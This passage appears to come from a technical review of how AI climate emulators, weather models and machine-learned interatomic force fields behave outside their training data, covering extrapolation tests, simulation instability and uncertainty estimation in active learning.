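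This was interpolation, as with Rasp and colleagues' cloud network trained on two climates. A tripled level lies between a doubled and a quadrupled one, so the test gives little evidence of what would happen at five times the base level.

Clark and colleagues also ran two tests in which the climate was still changing. In one, carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year for 70 years, quadrupling it. The network's surface temperature and rainfall followed SHiELD's well. In the stratosphere, however, its temperature fell abruptly in one simulated year and rose slightly in another, while SHiELD's declined steadily. The researchers suspect that the network had associated ranges of carbon dioxide with the typical stratosphere at each of its three training levels, so it jumped from one to another. Training on a gradually rising concentration made the jumps rarer or smaller but did not remove them.

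In the other test, carbon dioxide quadrupled overnight. ACE2-SOM ended in the correct climate, but its atmosphere warmed and moistened far too fast. The error shows up in a simple energy account:

change in the atmosphere's energy = energy entering at the top − energy leaving at the surface

In SHiELD, the heat and moisture the atmosphere gained roughly matched the energy supplied to it, but in ACE2-SOM the atmosphere gained heat and moisture without an equivalent supply of energy. ACE2-SOM seems to have learned which climate goes with each carbon dioxide level, but much less about how the atmosphere changes from one climate to another. Its average error in settled climates did not reveal this problem, because all the training and validation data came from settled climates.

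This test could be extended by withholding a whole emission scenario, such as one with moderate cuts, but that scenario may still closely resemble the training data. Suppose it reaches 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2080, while a high-emission scenario in the training data reaches 600 in 2055. The climates of those two years will be similar, though not identical, so the network has already trained on something close to the answer. Simulations of different scenarios also usually start from the same historical period, and a random split of years could put nearly identical weather in both the training and test data. A stricter test withholds the warmest scenario along with every year of the others that reaches the same range of temperature or carbon dioxide. Even this test would show only whether the network can imitate the physical model, including any errors in how that model represents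 clouds.

### Observed trends and a past climate

Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, ran ACE2 and NeuralGCM 37 times each and compared their regional trends from 1981 to 2014 with the observed trends in ERA5 and with those in a large collection of physical models. They counted a trend as captured if the ERA5 value fell within the middle 90% of a model's runs.

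Both AI models reproduced the rapid warming of the Arctic, probably partly because the researchers supplied the observed sea ice and sea temperatures. They also reproduced the warming high above the tropics, which the physical models exaggerate. Of all the models, ACE2 best reproduced how warming varies with height in the middle latitudes. Neither AI model reproduced the rise in extreme heat in the American Southwest or the drying of the air there, although ACE2 reproduced a similar drying in southern South America.

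The main weakness of the test is that the models had trained on much of the period. NeuralGCM's training years cover all 34 years of the trend. ACE2's cover 19 of them, and its developers used another five for validation, which leaves ten used for neither. Rucker and colleagues describe the test as in-distribution for this reason, and report that performance was similar in the training and test years. Their criterion is also easier to meet for models whose runs differ widely, because a wide range is more likely to include the observed value.

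The ranking shows why it is risky to choose a climate model by how well it reproduces such trends. ACE2 matched the trends as well as NeuralGCM did, and sometimes better, but NeuralGCM was far more plausible over a uniformly warmer ocean. ACE2 received the historical rise in carbon dioxide in the trend test and NeuralGCM did not, which may partly explain ACE2's results on the trends. Observed trends can expose a model that gets the recent past wrong, as they did with three of the AIMIP models, but they can't show whether a model has learned why the land warmed or only that it did.

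Past climates avoid some of this overlap. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test*, Subel and Zanna (2026) used the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when slight differences in the Earth's orbit and tilt gave the seasons a different pattern. They tested an ocean model, but the method would also suit models of the atmosphere. Their network learned from about 290 simulated years of the pre-industrial climate and advanced the ocean one month at a time. For the test, they supplied the winds, surface heat and sunlight from a mid-Holocene simulation by the physical model that had produced the training data.

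The network got the pattern of change largely right. For the shift in the seasonal temperature range of the upper Pacific, its correlation with the physical model was 0.87. But the spread of its changes across the map was only 0.66 times the spread of the true ones, a figure called the amplitude ratio. If the true changes at two places were +1 and −1 degrees, for example, predictions of +0.66 and −0.66 would have a perfect correlation but an amplitude ratio of 0.66. When Subel and Zanna instead used two networks, each trained and run in its own climate, the correlation was 0.99 and the ratio 1.03, so the shortfall came from the move to a new climate.

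They also tested whether a model could get the same result without learning how the ocean behaves. They built two simpler models that calculated the ocean's temperature directly from the current surface conditions, with no memory of its previous state. For the seasonal change, these models had correlations of only 0.13 and 0.27, so the full network had learned something they could not. On the standard El Niño index, the full network scored above 0.98, but the simpler of the two memoryless models scored 0.90, because the surface conditions supplied to it already contain most of the information needed to calculate the index. Many other tests in this field supply the observed sea temperatures, and their scores would be easier to interpret with a baseline like this.

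The network's response to the mid-Holocene got worse late in training, although its performance in the pre-industrial climate showed no sign of this. Subel and Zanna therefore reported results from a version saved early in training. They could detect the decline because they had the physical model's results for the mid-Holocene. Someone preparing a projection for 2080 would have no equivalent results to check against.

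The mid-Holocene tests a network on unfamiliar combinations of values more than on unfamiliar values. In any region, at most 0.01% of mid-Holocene ocean temperatures and salinities fell outside the range in the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with rising carbon dioxide. A network that fails this test is a poor candidate for the future, but passing does not show that it can handle water warmer than any in its training data. The correct answers came from a physical model rather than observations, because shells and sediments cannot provide monthly temperatures throughout the ocean.

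### When the truth arrives within days

Weather forecasts provide a much faster test of extrapolation. A record-breaking heatwave is outside the range of past data for that place, and temperature readings show within days whether the forecast was right. AI weather models work much like ACE2, but start from today's weather and run for about ten days. The best of them match or beat physics-based forecasts on average scores.

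Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, writing in *Science Advances* in April 2026, tested whether this lead holds in record-breaking weather. They selected cases in which heat, cold or wind was more extreme than anything at that location in the training data. They compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. HRES had smaller errors for all three kinds of record at nearly every forecast range.

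The AI forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. This pattern would arise if the models tended not to forecast values far beyond the old record. For example, if the old record is 40 °C and a model never forecasts more than that, its forecast will be at least one degree too low for a new record of 41 °C and at least four degrees too low for one of 44 °C.

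Choosing cases by their outcome is slightly unfair to any forecaster. If a good forecast of 38 °C is equally likely to be too high or too low, it will still always be too low on the days that reached 40 °C. But HRES had the same disadvantage and did better on the same events. The AI models also forecast too few records overall, and that count doesn't depend on choosing days by their outcome.

The comparison can't show whether missing data caused the errors, because the AI models differ from HRES in many other ways. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of missing data in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (*PNAS*) by training several versions of one AI model, FourCastNet. One version used all the data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of five classes,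 but kept the weaker storms. They then tested the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, so the usual score would not have distinguished them. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. Its training data included many weak storms, but it did not extrapolate from them to stronger ones. It would predict a much weaker storm than the one approaching, which is more dangerous than overestimating the storm.

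Other versions of the model were trained without strong cyclones from one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin. Training on strong storms elsewhere had partly made up for the missing examples, even though a network could in principle have learned separate rules for each region.

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai with about twice the highest rainfall in the training data for the region. *Predicting beyond training data via extrapolation versus translocation* reports that GraphCast forecast the event accurately eight days ahead, while FuXi predicted a storm but too little rain. The researchers attribute GraphCast's success to similar or stronger storms elsewhere in its training data, and found no sign that it had extrapolated from weaker ones near Dubai. Subel and Zanna summarise the researchers'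 work as showing that AI models can reproduce extremes within the training distribution but not novel ones. That distribution covers the whole world, so a local record may still fall within it if similar weather is ordinary somewhere else.

This gives some reason for optimism about moderate warming, because many places will get weather that resembles today's weather somewhere warmer. The case is weaker for the hottest places, where the models have no warmer region to learn from, and for an ocean that warms everywhere at once.

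All three AI models in the record-breaking comparison produce a single forecast. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes. If a storm is equally likely to bring 20 or 100 millimetres of rain, the forecast that minimises the expected squared error is 60, which is certain to be wrong. Newer probabilistic models can forecast both possibilities, which should help with this part of the problem. In AIMIP, ArchesWeatherGen, which samples at random, tended to come closest to the true day-to-day variation in the weather.

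Random sampling does not supply examples of weather missing from the training data, and the AIMIP results suggest that it does not make models extrapolate reliably. ArchesWeatherGen missed the extra warming over land, as did its single-forecast counterpart. cBottle and MD-1.5 also generate random samples, and both predicted that land would cool when the sea warmed. Tests like Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues' are needed to show whether probabilistic forecasts do better on record heat, cold and wind. These tests must also compare the probability a model gave to each record with how often such records occurred, because a model could include every record among its possibilities by spreading its forecasts very widely.

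## Machine-learned force fields: low test error and unstable simulations

Molecular dynamics, the usual method for simulating atoms, calculates how they move under the forces between them. Chemists use it to estimate, for example, how quickly lithium ions travel through a battery material. A simulation of a few hundred atoms often takes more than a million steps, far more than ACE2 needs to simulate several decades of weather.

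The calculation starts from an energy function E(x), which gives the potential energy of the atoms at positions x. The force on each atom is the negative gradient of the energy:

F(x) = −∂E/∂x

For example, a chemical bond behaves roughly like a spring. If a bond of stiffness k is stretched by a distance d, its energy is ½kd² and the force is −kd, which pulls the bond back towards its resting length.

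At each step, the program calculates the forces on the atoms, works out their accelerations and moves each atom slightly. The steps must be short enough to follow the vibrations of the atoms, typically 0.25 to 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond). One nanosecond therefore takes between 500,000 and 4 million steps. A thermostat usually adjusts the velocities to keep the temperature steady. Researchers average over the run to obtain properties such as the rate of diffusion, and rarely care about the exact path of any atom.

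### A network in place of a quantum calculation

Accurate energies and forces usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that one DFT step with 149 atoms took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors. At that rate, a million steps would take 231 days. NequIP, a learned force field, took 18 milliseconds per step on one processor, or five hours for a million steps.

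A learned force field is usually a neural network fitted to energies and forces from DFT. Most current designs treat the atoms as a graph, in which each atom exchanges information with neighbours inside a cutoff distance. The network predicts an energy, which the program differentiates to obtain the forces. Some networks cover only one material, while general-purpose models cover much of the periodic table. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026) calls the common label "universal" aspirational, because these models often need further training for a particular material.

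Unlike climate modellers, chemists can check a prediction for an unfamiliar arrangement of atoms by running DFT on it. Doing so at every simulation step would cancel out the time the network saves.

### One bad force among a million steps

The standard test of a force field is its average force error on held-out configurations (arrangements of atoms). These often come from the same DFT simulation as the training data. One water dataset, for instance, contains 100,000 configurations recorded 10 femtoseconds apart. If 90,000 randomly chosen ones go into training, almost every test configuration has a training configuration immediately before or after it.

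A simulation uses the network's predicted forces to compute each new configuration, so every simulation is a rollout and can produce self-induced shift. A small force error is usually harmless because the new configuration still resembles the training data. Occasionally the error leads to a configuration unlike the training data, where the next predicted force is less accurate.

Suppose each step has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving familiar territory. Over a million steps, the chance of doing so at least once is

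1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. A test set of 2,000 configurations would have only a 0.2% chance of including such a case. To reduce the risk for the whole run to 5%, the chance per step would have to be about 5 in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take nearly 60 million failure-free tests. Real steps are not independent, and a simulation may wander back to familiar configurations, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the problem.

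Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) brought this problem to wide attention in *Forces are not Enough*. Earlier studies had mostly run simulations with a single model, or compared models only on their force errors. Fu and colleagues compared many models in simulations of small organic molecules, water, a short peptide and a lithium conductor, running each for 150,000 to 2.5 million steps. Models with lower force errors did not reliably produce better simulations, and some simulations became unstable. They used a toy example to show how this could happen. In it, one model is more accurate on average but predicts extreme forces in a small region. Those errors barely affect the average, but a long simulation may enter the region.

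### Five networks and one nanocrystal

Usman and colleagues studied the problem in a cadmium selenide nanocrystal about 2 nanometres across, with chlorine atoms on its surface. These crystals are useful in displays, and much of their behaviour depends on the surface, where atoms have fewer neighbours and can rearrange.

The data came from a DFT simulation at 300 kelvin (27 °C). After letting the crystal settle, the team recorded 3,000 configurations over 7.5 picoseconds (thousandths of a nanosecond). They chose 1,000 varied configurations for training and held out the rest. They then trained five network designs on the same data and tried to simulate one nanosecond with each, 133 times as long as the recorded simulation. A surface rearrangement that happens about once in 100 picoseconds would probably be missing from the data but would occur about ten times in a full run.

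When a network proved unstable, the team retrained it with additional configurations on which ten versions of it had disagreed, using DFT to supply the correct forces. The errors below are for the network size used in the simulations, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å).

| Network | Held-out force error | Configurations added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro | 12 | 95 | Still unstable |
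| MACE | 24 | 34 | Stable for 1 ns after the additions |
| NequIP | 28 | 0 | Stable for 1 ns |
| PaiNN | 34 | 100 | Still unstable, but with fewer highly uncertain steps |
| SchNet | 89 | Repeated rounds | Failed within 40 picoseconds, with no improvement |

Allegro had less than half of NequIP's error but was unstable even with 95 more configurations. SchNet was worst on both error and stability, so its error was a good reason to reject it, but error did not help in choosing among the other models.

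The models described as unstable failed to different degrees. SchNet broke down after about 5 picoseconds, and its ten versions disagreed thousands of times more than those of the other designs. The reported problem with PaiNN and Allegro was that their versions repeatedly disagreed by more than a fixed limit.

The evidence for the successes is also limited, because Usman and colleagues tested only one starting structure at one temperature. By the formula behind the 3/n rule, a model that completes a single run could still have a chance of failing another run as high as 95%. NequIP's result is encouraging, but anyone planning to use it for this crystal should repeat the run from several starting points.

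Usman and colleagues expect that more varied training data may barely reduce the average error, which is already low for several designs. They think it would mainly improve the models' behaviour in rare configurations.

A completed run shows only that the simulation did not explode during that run. A stable simulation can still give wrong values for physical properties, and a network can accurately reproduce DFT results that are themselves wrong.

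### Why simulations explode

Atoms repel each other strongly at very short distances, but most training data contain few atoms that close together. In *Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials with Physics-Informed Pretraining*, Zheng and Fung (2026) plotted the energies two networks learned for silica and found unphysical patterns at distances below 1 ångström. If a network predicts attraction where there should be repulsion, two atoms that drift too close will move closer still. The network may then predict an enormous force, which throws the atoms apart.

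Zheng and Fung trained networks first on energies and forces from a simple physical formula that includes this repulsion, and then on DFT data. This consistently improved accuracy and stability across three sets of materials and three network designs. The formula is less accurate than DFT near normal bond lengths, but it has the right general shape where DFT data are missing.

Simulations can also become unstable when the predicted forces don't come from any energy function. Some networks predict forces directly instead of differentiating an energy, which Behler and colleagues say makes them two to three times as fast. The simulated atoms can then move around a loop and return to their starting positions with more energy than they had at the start. Real isolated atoms can't do this, because their total energy is constant.

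*MLIP Arena* (2025), a public benchmark, measures this energy drift in 5-picosecond simulations with no thermostat. The simulations start from structures in each model's training set, with velocities typical of 1,000 kelvin. The benchmark divides each run into 500-femtosecond windows and records the change in total energy over each window. It also calculates the differential entropy of the structure at the middle of each window, which measures how surprising its local arrangements of atoms are compared with those in a large set of training structures.

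ORB and Equiformer, which predict forces directly, had larger energy drift in more surprising structures, and their structures became more surprising as the run continued. The forces they predicted had moved the atoms away from the training data. Surprise and drift may each increase the other, since extra energy heats the atoms and hotter atoms reach more unusual arrangements. In models that compute forces by differentiating an energy, drift had little relationship to surprise, and the structures did not become steadily more surprising.

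The benchmark also rotates structures. If a crystal turns by 90 degrees, the forces on its atoms should turn with it. Two versions of ORB, which have to learn this rule from data, violated it more severely the more surprising the structure was. The other models tested have the rule built in, so their predictions followed it for every structure. Like DeepTest's synthetic fog, these checks don't need correct answers from DFT. But they can't establish accuracy, because a network that predicted zero force on every atom would conserve energy and pass every rotation test.

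*MLIP Arena* also includes harsher tests, such as raising the pressure to 500 gigapascals, about five million times atmospheric pressure. ORBv2 and many earlier models could not sustain this compression, which *MLIP Arena* attributes to their lack of built-in repulsion. Even in these tests, a step counts as valid if the structure exists and its predicted energy is finite, so a run can pass when its physics is badly wrong.

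### Stable simulations with wrong properties

Wehrhan, Walewski and colleagues (2025) simulated water at 300 kelvin for 500,000 steps as part of *MLIPAudit*, a set of benchmarks for molecules, liquids and proteins. Water should be liquid at that temperature, but it was crystalline in the simulation with MACE-MP, a general-purpose model.

The evidence was the radial distribution function, which gives the density of atoms at each distance from a chosen atom. In liquid water, the density of oxygen atoms around another oxygen has a broad peak near 2.8 ångströms, and the peaks beyond it soon fade. In crystalline water, the peaks are sharp and continue to long distances. MACE-MP was trained mainly on inorganic crystals, and Wehrhan and colleagues acknowledge that it was poorly suited to this task, but they included it because many researchers treat it as a reference model. Two other public models,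 UMA-Small and MACE-OFF, matched the experimental curve well.

Most models scored perfectly on *MLIPAudit*'s separate stability test, which runs for 100,000 steps and checks for sudden temperature spikes and drifting hydrogen atoms. MACE-MP even scored 0.79 out of 1 on proteins and peptides. Wehrhan and colleagues take this as a sign that those simulations were too short to assess how the molecules behave.

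Some properties come out wrong simply because the training data come mostly from atomic arrangements near equilibrium, where forces are small. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) found that three general-purpose models trained on such data, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, underestimated how steeply the energy rises away from equilibrium. Their predicted energies and forces were too low for surfaces, defects and other high-energy arrangements.

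The spring shows why a test near equilibrium can miss this. If the learned stiffness is 20% too low, every force is 20% too weak, but near the resting length the forces are small, so the errors are too. Further away, the errors are larger and matter much more. Suppose an ion must cross an energy barrier of 0.5 electronvolts to move through a crystal, and the model predicts a barrier of 0.4. At 300 kelvin, the simulated ion would cross about 48 times as often as the real one, according to the usual exponential formula for crossing rates. The simulation could run smoothly and still greatly overestimate how well the material conducts ions.

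The same study found that training on one additional data point could effectively correct the softening. This is plausible in the spring example, where one correct force away from equilibrium is enough to determine the missing stiffness everywhere. Errors that vary between configurations would need more data. *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) also reports that further training improved accuracy outside the training distribution, including for battery electrolytes and defects in metals. But researchers often collect the additional configurations by running the original model. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to measure how softening affects the quality of data collected this way.

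Force error is a better guide to average accuracy than the nanocrystal results might suggest. *Dyna-Mat* (Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations from 15 general-purpose models with 17 DFT simulations of metals, alloys, perovskites, layered materials and molecular crystals. Models with lower force errors generally reproduced the arrangement and vibrations of the atoms better. The group of models trained on the widest range of data had a median force error of 0.054 electronvolts per ångström, compared with 0.166 for the group with the smallest training sets. Its error in the vibrations was about 17%, compared with about 25%.

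Run length probably explains part of the difference. Most *Dyna-Mat* simulations had 80,000 steps, so a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per step would occur in only about 8% of them. Such runs are a better test of whether a model gets typical behaviour right than of whether it withstands rare events.

Averages over many materials can also hide a serious failure. For a platinum-cobalt alloy, UMA-M-P1, one of the newer models, had an error of 21.5% in the radial distribution function, compared with 12.2% for the worst model in the oldest group. Gawkowski and colleagues had fixed the simulated cell at its experimental size, which was far from equilibrium for UMA-M-P1. Letting the cell adjust before the run gave reasonable pressures with a smaller model from the same family.

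### Unfamiliar molecules

Shifts can also come from users, who apply general-purpose models to new molecules. *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields* (Kreiman and Krishnapriyan, 2025) examined changes in the atoms present (including their number), the size of the forces, and the pattern of connections in the graph. Across four large models, two of which had trained on more than 100 million structures each, force errors were 2 to 10 times larger on unfamiliar structures.

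A structure counted as unfamiliar if it was more than one standard deviation from the training average on any of these measures. This is a loose criterion, since about a third of a normally distributed training set would meet it on a single measure. Large forces also tend to produce larger absolute errors even if the percentage error stays the same. Still, a user can't assume that the average test error applies to a molecule with an unusual shape or strongly compressed bonds.

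Their first remedy changes the graph and leaves the network alone. Suppose three atoms lie in a row, 2 ångströms apart. With a cutoff of 3 ångströms, the end atoms connect only to the middle one. With a cutoff of 5, all three connect to each other. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan summarise such patterns with the eigenvalues of a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian:

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

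Here A records which atoms are connected, D records how many connections each has, and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2 for the row and 0, 1.5 and 1.5 for the fully connected trio. In a fully connected group of 100 atoms, all but one of the eigenvalues are about 1.01. Training graphs are usually well connected, so their eigenvalues cluster around 1. For each new molecule, the method tries several cutoffs and uses the one that gives eigenvalues closest to those of the training graphs.

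The other remedy, test-time training, does change the network. During training, the network learns from a physical formula that is quick to compute, as well as from DFT. When a new molecule arrives, the program applies the formula to it and adjusts the network's internal representation to fit the results. It then uses the adjusted network to predict the DFT forces. This takes little computation because it needs no new DFT calculations.

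Both remedies reduced errors significantly, but errors stayed higher than on familiar molecules. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan see this as evidence that existing networks could generalise better with better training. Test-time training makes assurance harder because each new molecule can produce a different set of parameters. Tests therefore have to cover the adjustment procedure as well as the original network.

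### When the reference labels are wrong

A force field can match its DFT test data perfectly and still be wrong about the material, because DFT depends on approximations and on numerical settings, such as how finely it represents the electrons. Behler and colleagues warn that if a dataset has a consistent error, the model will inherit it, and validation against the same dataset won't reveal it. Different treatments of magnetism can give qualitatively different forces for the same atoms. Combining datasets computed with different treatments, or moving a model from one to another, has the same effect as concept shift.

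Pressure may be an example. In *Dyna-Mat*, pressure errors did not fall steadily in newer models, and were only weakly related to errors in the forces or the arrangement of atoms. Gawkowski and colleagues suspect the stress labels, from which a model learns to predict pressure. Several large datasets used settings that were adequate for energies and forces but perhaps too coarse for stress. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the reference simulations used different settings from some of the training data, which may explain part of the measured error.

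A higher-level quantum calculation or an experiment could expose such a fault, but more held-out data from the same source or a longer simulation would not. Behler and colleagues point out that a model uncertainty of 5 meV per atom means little if DFT is uncertain by 50 meV per atom for the same property. They suggest combining large DFT datasets with smaller amounts of more accurate data, or adjusting models to match experiments. A mismatch with experiment can be hard to interpret, however, because it could come from the force field, from DFT or from a simulation that was too short.

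## Force fields that collect their own training data

Usman and colleagues stabilised their MACE network by retraining it on configurations about which its versions had disagreed. This is active learning, in which the current model's uncertainty determines which data to collect next. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, describe it as a loop:

1. Generate candidate configurations, usually by running a simulation with the current force field.
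2. Score each one by how uncertain the force field is about it, or by how little it resembles the training data.
3. Calculate energies and forces for the selected configurations, usually with DFT.
4. Retrain the force field and start again, until the uncertainty stays below a chosen limit.

The training data are therefore non-stationary by design, and the shift is self-induced:

data for round t + 1 = data for round t + uncertain configurations found with model t

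Chance differences between models lead to different simulations, and so to different data. In *Machine learning potentials from transfer learning of periodic correlated electronic structure methods* (2022), five runs of the same loop for liquid water produced five different sets of 200 configurations.

### Learning while a crystal melts

*On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues, 2019) introduces FLARE, a system that runs this loop during a simulation. FLARE predicts forces with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that compares a new configuration with stored ones and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

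FLARE estimates a noise level, the error that remains even when an atom's surroundings are familiar. Part of this error arises because the model considers only pairs and triples of nearby atoms. FLARE also estimates how much uncertainty each atom's unfamiliar surroundings add. In a test on 32 aluminium atoms, the program ran DFT whenever the added uncertainty in any force exceeded the noise level. It then stored the most uncertain atom's surroundings and updated the model.

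The simulation lasted 10 picoseconds. Most DFT calculations in the first half came within about 30 steps of the start. Halfway through, the researchers melted the crystal by speeding up its atoms, and the program immediately began running DFT often again. The whole run used fewer than 100 DFT calculations, and a similar run for silicon used 133. The team then ran a separate simulation with the finished silicon model and checked ten configurations with DFT. The force error was 0.077 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å), about 5% of the larger forces.

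In a longer, one-nanosecond run of an aluminium crystal with one atom missing, FLARE triggered no DFT calculations after the first 400 picoseconds. This is reassuring only if the model's estimated uncertainty would have risen when its predictions were wrong.

### Three models that agree on the wrong answer

Most neural force fields don't output an uncertainty, so researchers commonly train an ensemble of three to eight networks, with different random starting weights or on different parts of the data, and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. This often works because flexible networks tend to make similar predictions where they have data and diverge elsewhere.

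A simple bond shows how it can fail. Suppose the true force on a bond compressed by d ångströms is

F = 10d + 50d³

The training data include only compressions of up to 0.1 Å, where the cubic term adds at most 0.05 eV/Å. Three straight-line models, each fitted to a different sample of these data, have stiffnesses of 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4.

| Compression | Predictions (eV/Å) | Spread | True force | Error of the average |
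|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Å | 1.02, 1.03, 1.04 | 0.008 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 Å | 5.10, 5.15, 5.20 | 0.04 | 11.25 | 6.10 |

Between the two rows, the spread grows fivefold and the error about three-hundredfold. If the program runs DFT only when the spread exceeds 0.1 eV/Å, it accepts the second prediction. The reason is a simple identity:

average squared error of the models = (average prediction − truth)² + spread²

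The ensemble measures only the last term, so it misses any error that all its members share. Members trained on the same data with the same design can have much of their error in common. Here they share a straight-line form. They might also share incorrect DFT labels or a cutoff distance. If no model receives information from beyond 5 Å, moving an ion from 6 to 9 Å away changes neither the predictions nor their spread. *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2022) warns that predictions can be wrong in this way even when the estimated uncertainty is low.

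Tests on real materials have found similar problems. Kahle and Zipoli (2021), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, compared spread with error on out-of-distribution data in four case studies. The ensembles were often overconfident and needed separate calibration for each material and network design. *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) reports tests of networks trained on liquid silicon. The test structures included crystals, defects and surfaces. Spread and error were hardly related, and along some paths between configurations the spread fell while the error rose.

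### Distance from the training data

A Gaussian process bases its uncertainty on distance from the stored configurations. With one stored configuration, no noise and a common choice of similarity function, the uncertainty at distance d is

σ = s × √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades and s is the largest uncertainty the model can report. At d = ℓ, σ is about 0.8s. At 3ℓ it is almost exactly s, and at 30ℓ it is still s, however large the error has become.

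The uncertainty from FLARE's Gaussian process also has an upper limit. Vandermause and colleagues trained the model on aluminium with atoms displaced by up to 5% of the crystal spacing, then tested it on displacements of up to 50%, which raised the average force from 0.50 to 28.6 eV/Å. Beyond 20%, the uncertainty was close to its limit and far below the true error, so it could not serve as an error bar. It was still above the noise level, which would have triggered a DFT calculation.

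Other methods measure distance between features, the numbers a model uses to describe an atom's surroundings. One of them, the extrapolation grade, treats the features as a vector and calculates the factor by which the volume spanned by the training vectors would grow if the new vector replaced one of them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span an area of 1. Replacing the first with (3, 1) gives an area of 3, so the grade is 3. Chepkasov and colleagues explain that a grade above 1 indicates extrapolation, while one above about 10 usually means the configuration is too extreme to trust even temporarily.

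How familiar the features are doesn't always indicate how large the error is. In *On-the-fly machine learning force field generation*, Jinnouchi, Karsai and Kresse (2019) used a feature measure that is near 0 when the stored data cover an atom's surroundings and near 1 when they don't. In magnesium oxide, the force error could be relatively large even when this measure was tiny, so their program relied mainly on a statistical error estimate.

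Feature distance can still be useful for choosing data. In *Full-data accuracy with fewer labels for training and fine-tuning machine-learning force fields*, Bi, Wang and Cheng (2026) calculated uncertainty from the features in a network's last layer, which requires only one network. Among 1,646 configurations of water, the 5% with the highest energy uncertainty included about 38% of those with the largest energy errors, compared with 5% for a random choice. For forces, the figure was only about 11%.

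### Training a second model to predict errors

*Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Mehdi, Cho and Isayev, 2026) presents PROBE, an alternative to ensembles. It cites *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that ensemble uncertainty can level off or even fall as errors grow.

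PROBE is a small classifier attached to a trained force field, whose parameters stay fixed. For each molecule, its inputs are the force field's internal description of every atom, the predicted energy, the number of atoms and, where available, the atomic charges. It learns from known errors to estimate the probability that the energy error exceeds the median error on the training data. For the force field AIMNet2, that median was 1.64 kilocalories per mole.

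On 3.76 million held-out molecules, PROBE correctly classified 71.6% as reliable or unreliable, compared with 57.6% for the spread of four AIMNet2 models. Calling every molecule reliable would have scored 60%. The comparison was slightly unfair to the ensemble, because the test labelled the half of the molecules with the larger spread unreliable when only 40% were. This capped the ensemble's score at 90%, still far above what it achieved. PROBE's accuracy rose to 93.2% on the 24% of molecules for which it gave either answer a probability of at least 0.9.

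PROBE often flagged molecules containing iodine, boron or selenium. Its most confident warnings also included molecules with bromine, unusual phosphorus–halogen groups, or sulphur with more bonds than usual. In a separate library of 2.4 million biologically relevant molecules, it rated 18% as unreliable, and these tended to be larger, more polar and more flexible. The library had no reference energies, so nobody could check these ratings.

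The results don't establish that PROBE would work under a large shift. It is also a learned model, so Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility results apply to it as much as to the force field. PROBE can learn that the force field is unreliable for iodine if its training data include iodine-containing molecules with large errors, but it has no such examples for an element missing from the data. Mehdi and colleagues expect worse performance in completely unfamiliar chemical environments. They propose training on molecules made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen and testing on heavy halogens or transition metals, but leave this to future work.

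Retraining the force field during active learning changes both its errors and the internal descriptions that PROBE uses. The researchers state that the boundary between reliable and unreliable predictions needs recalibrating whenever the force field changes. They tested only energy errors, but the stability of a simulation depends on forces.

### Why errors from different rounds are not comparable

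Researchers often set aside part of their data for testing. If they do this again in every round, the test set changes along with the model. For example, the data might be 90% ordinary configurations and 10% strained ones in the first round, but 60% strained by the fifth because the loop has collected so many of them.

| | Error on ordinary configurations | Error on strained configurations | Error on that round's test set |
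|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| Round 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.136 |

The model has improved on both kinds of configuration, but its reported error has risen by 43%. The error would have fallen to 0.056 on the first round's mix. The opposite can happen if researchers filter out difficult configurations. *Benchmarking short-range machine learning potentials for atomistic simulations of metal/electrolyte interfaces* (2026) took new training data from simulations that had become unstable, but discarded unlikely configurations to keep the data close to what simulations typically encounter at 300 kelvin. This is reasonable for training, but a test set filtered the same way would contain fewer of the configurations most likely to cause trouble.

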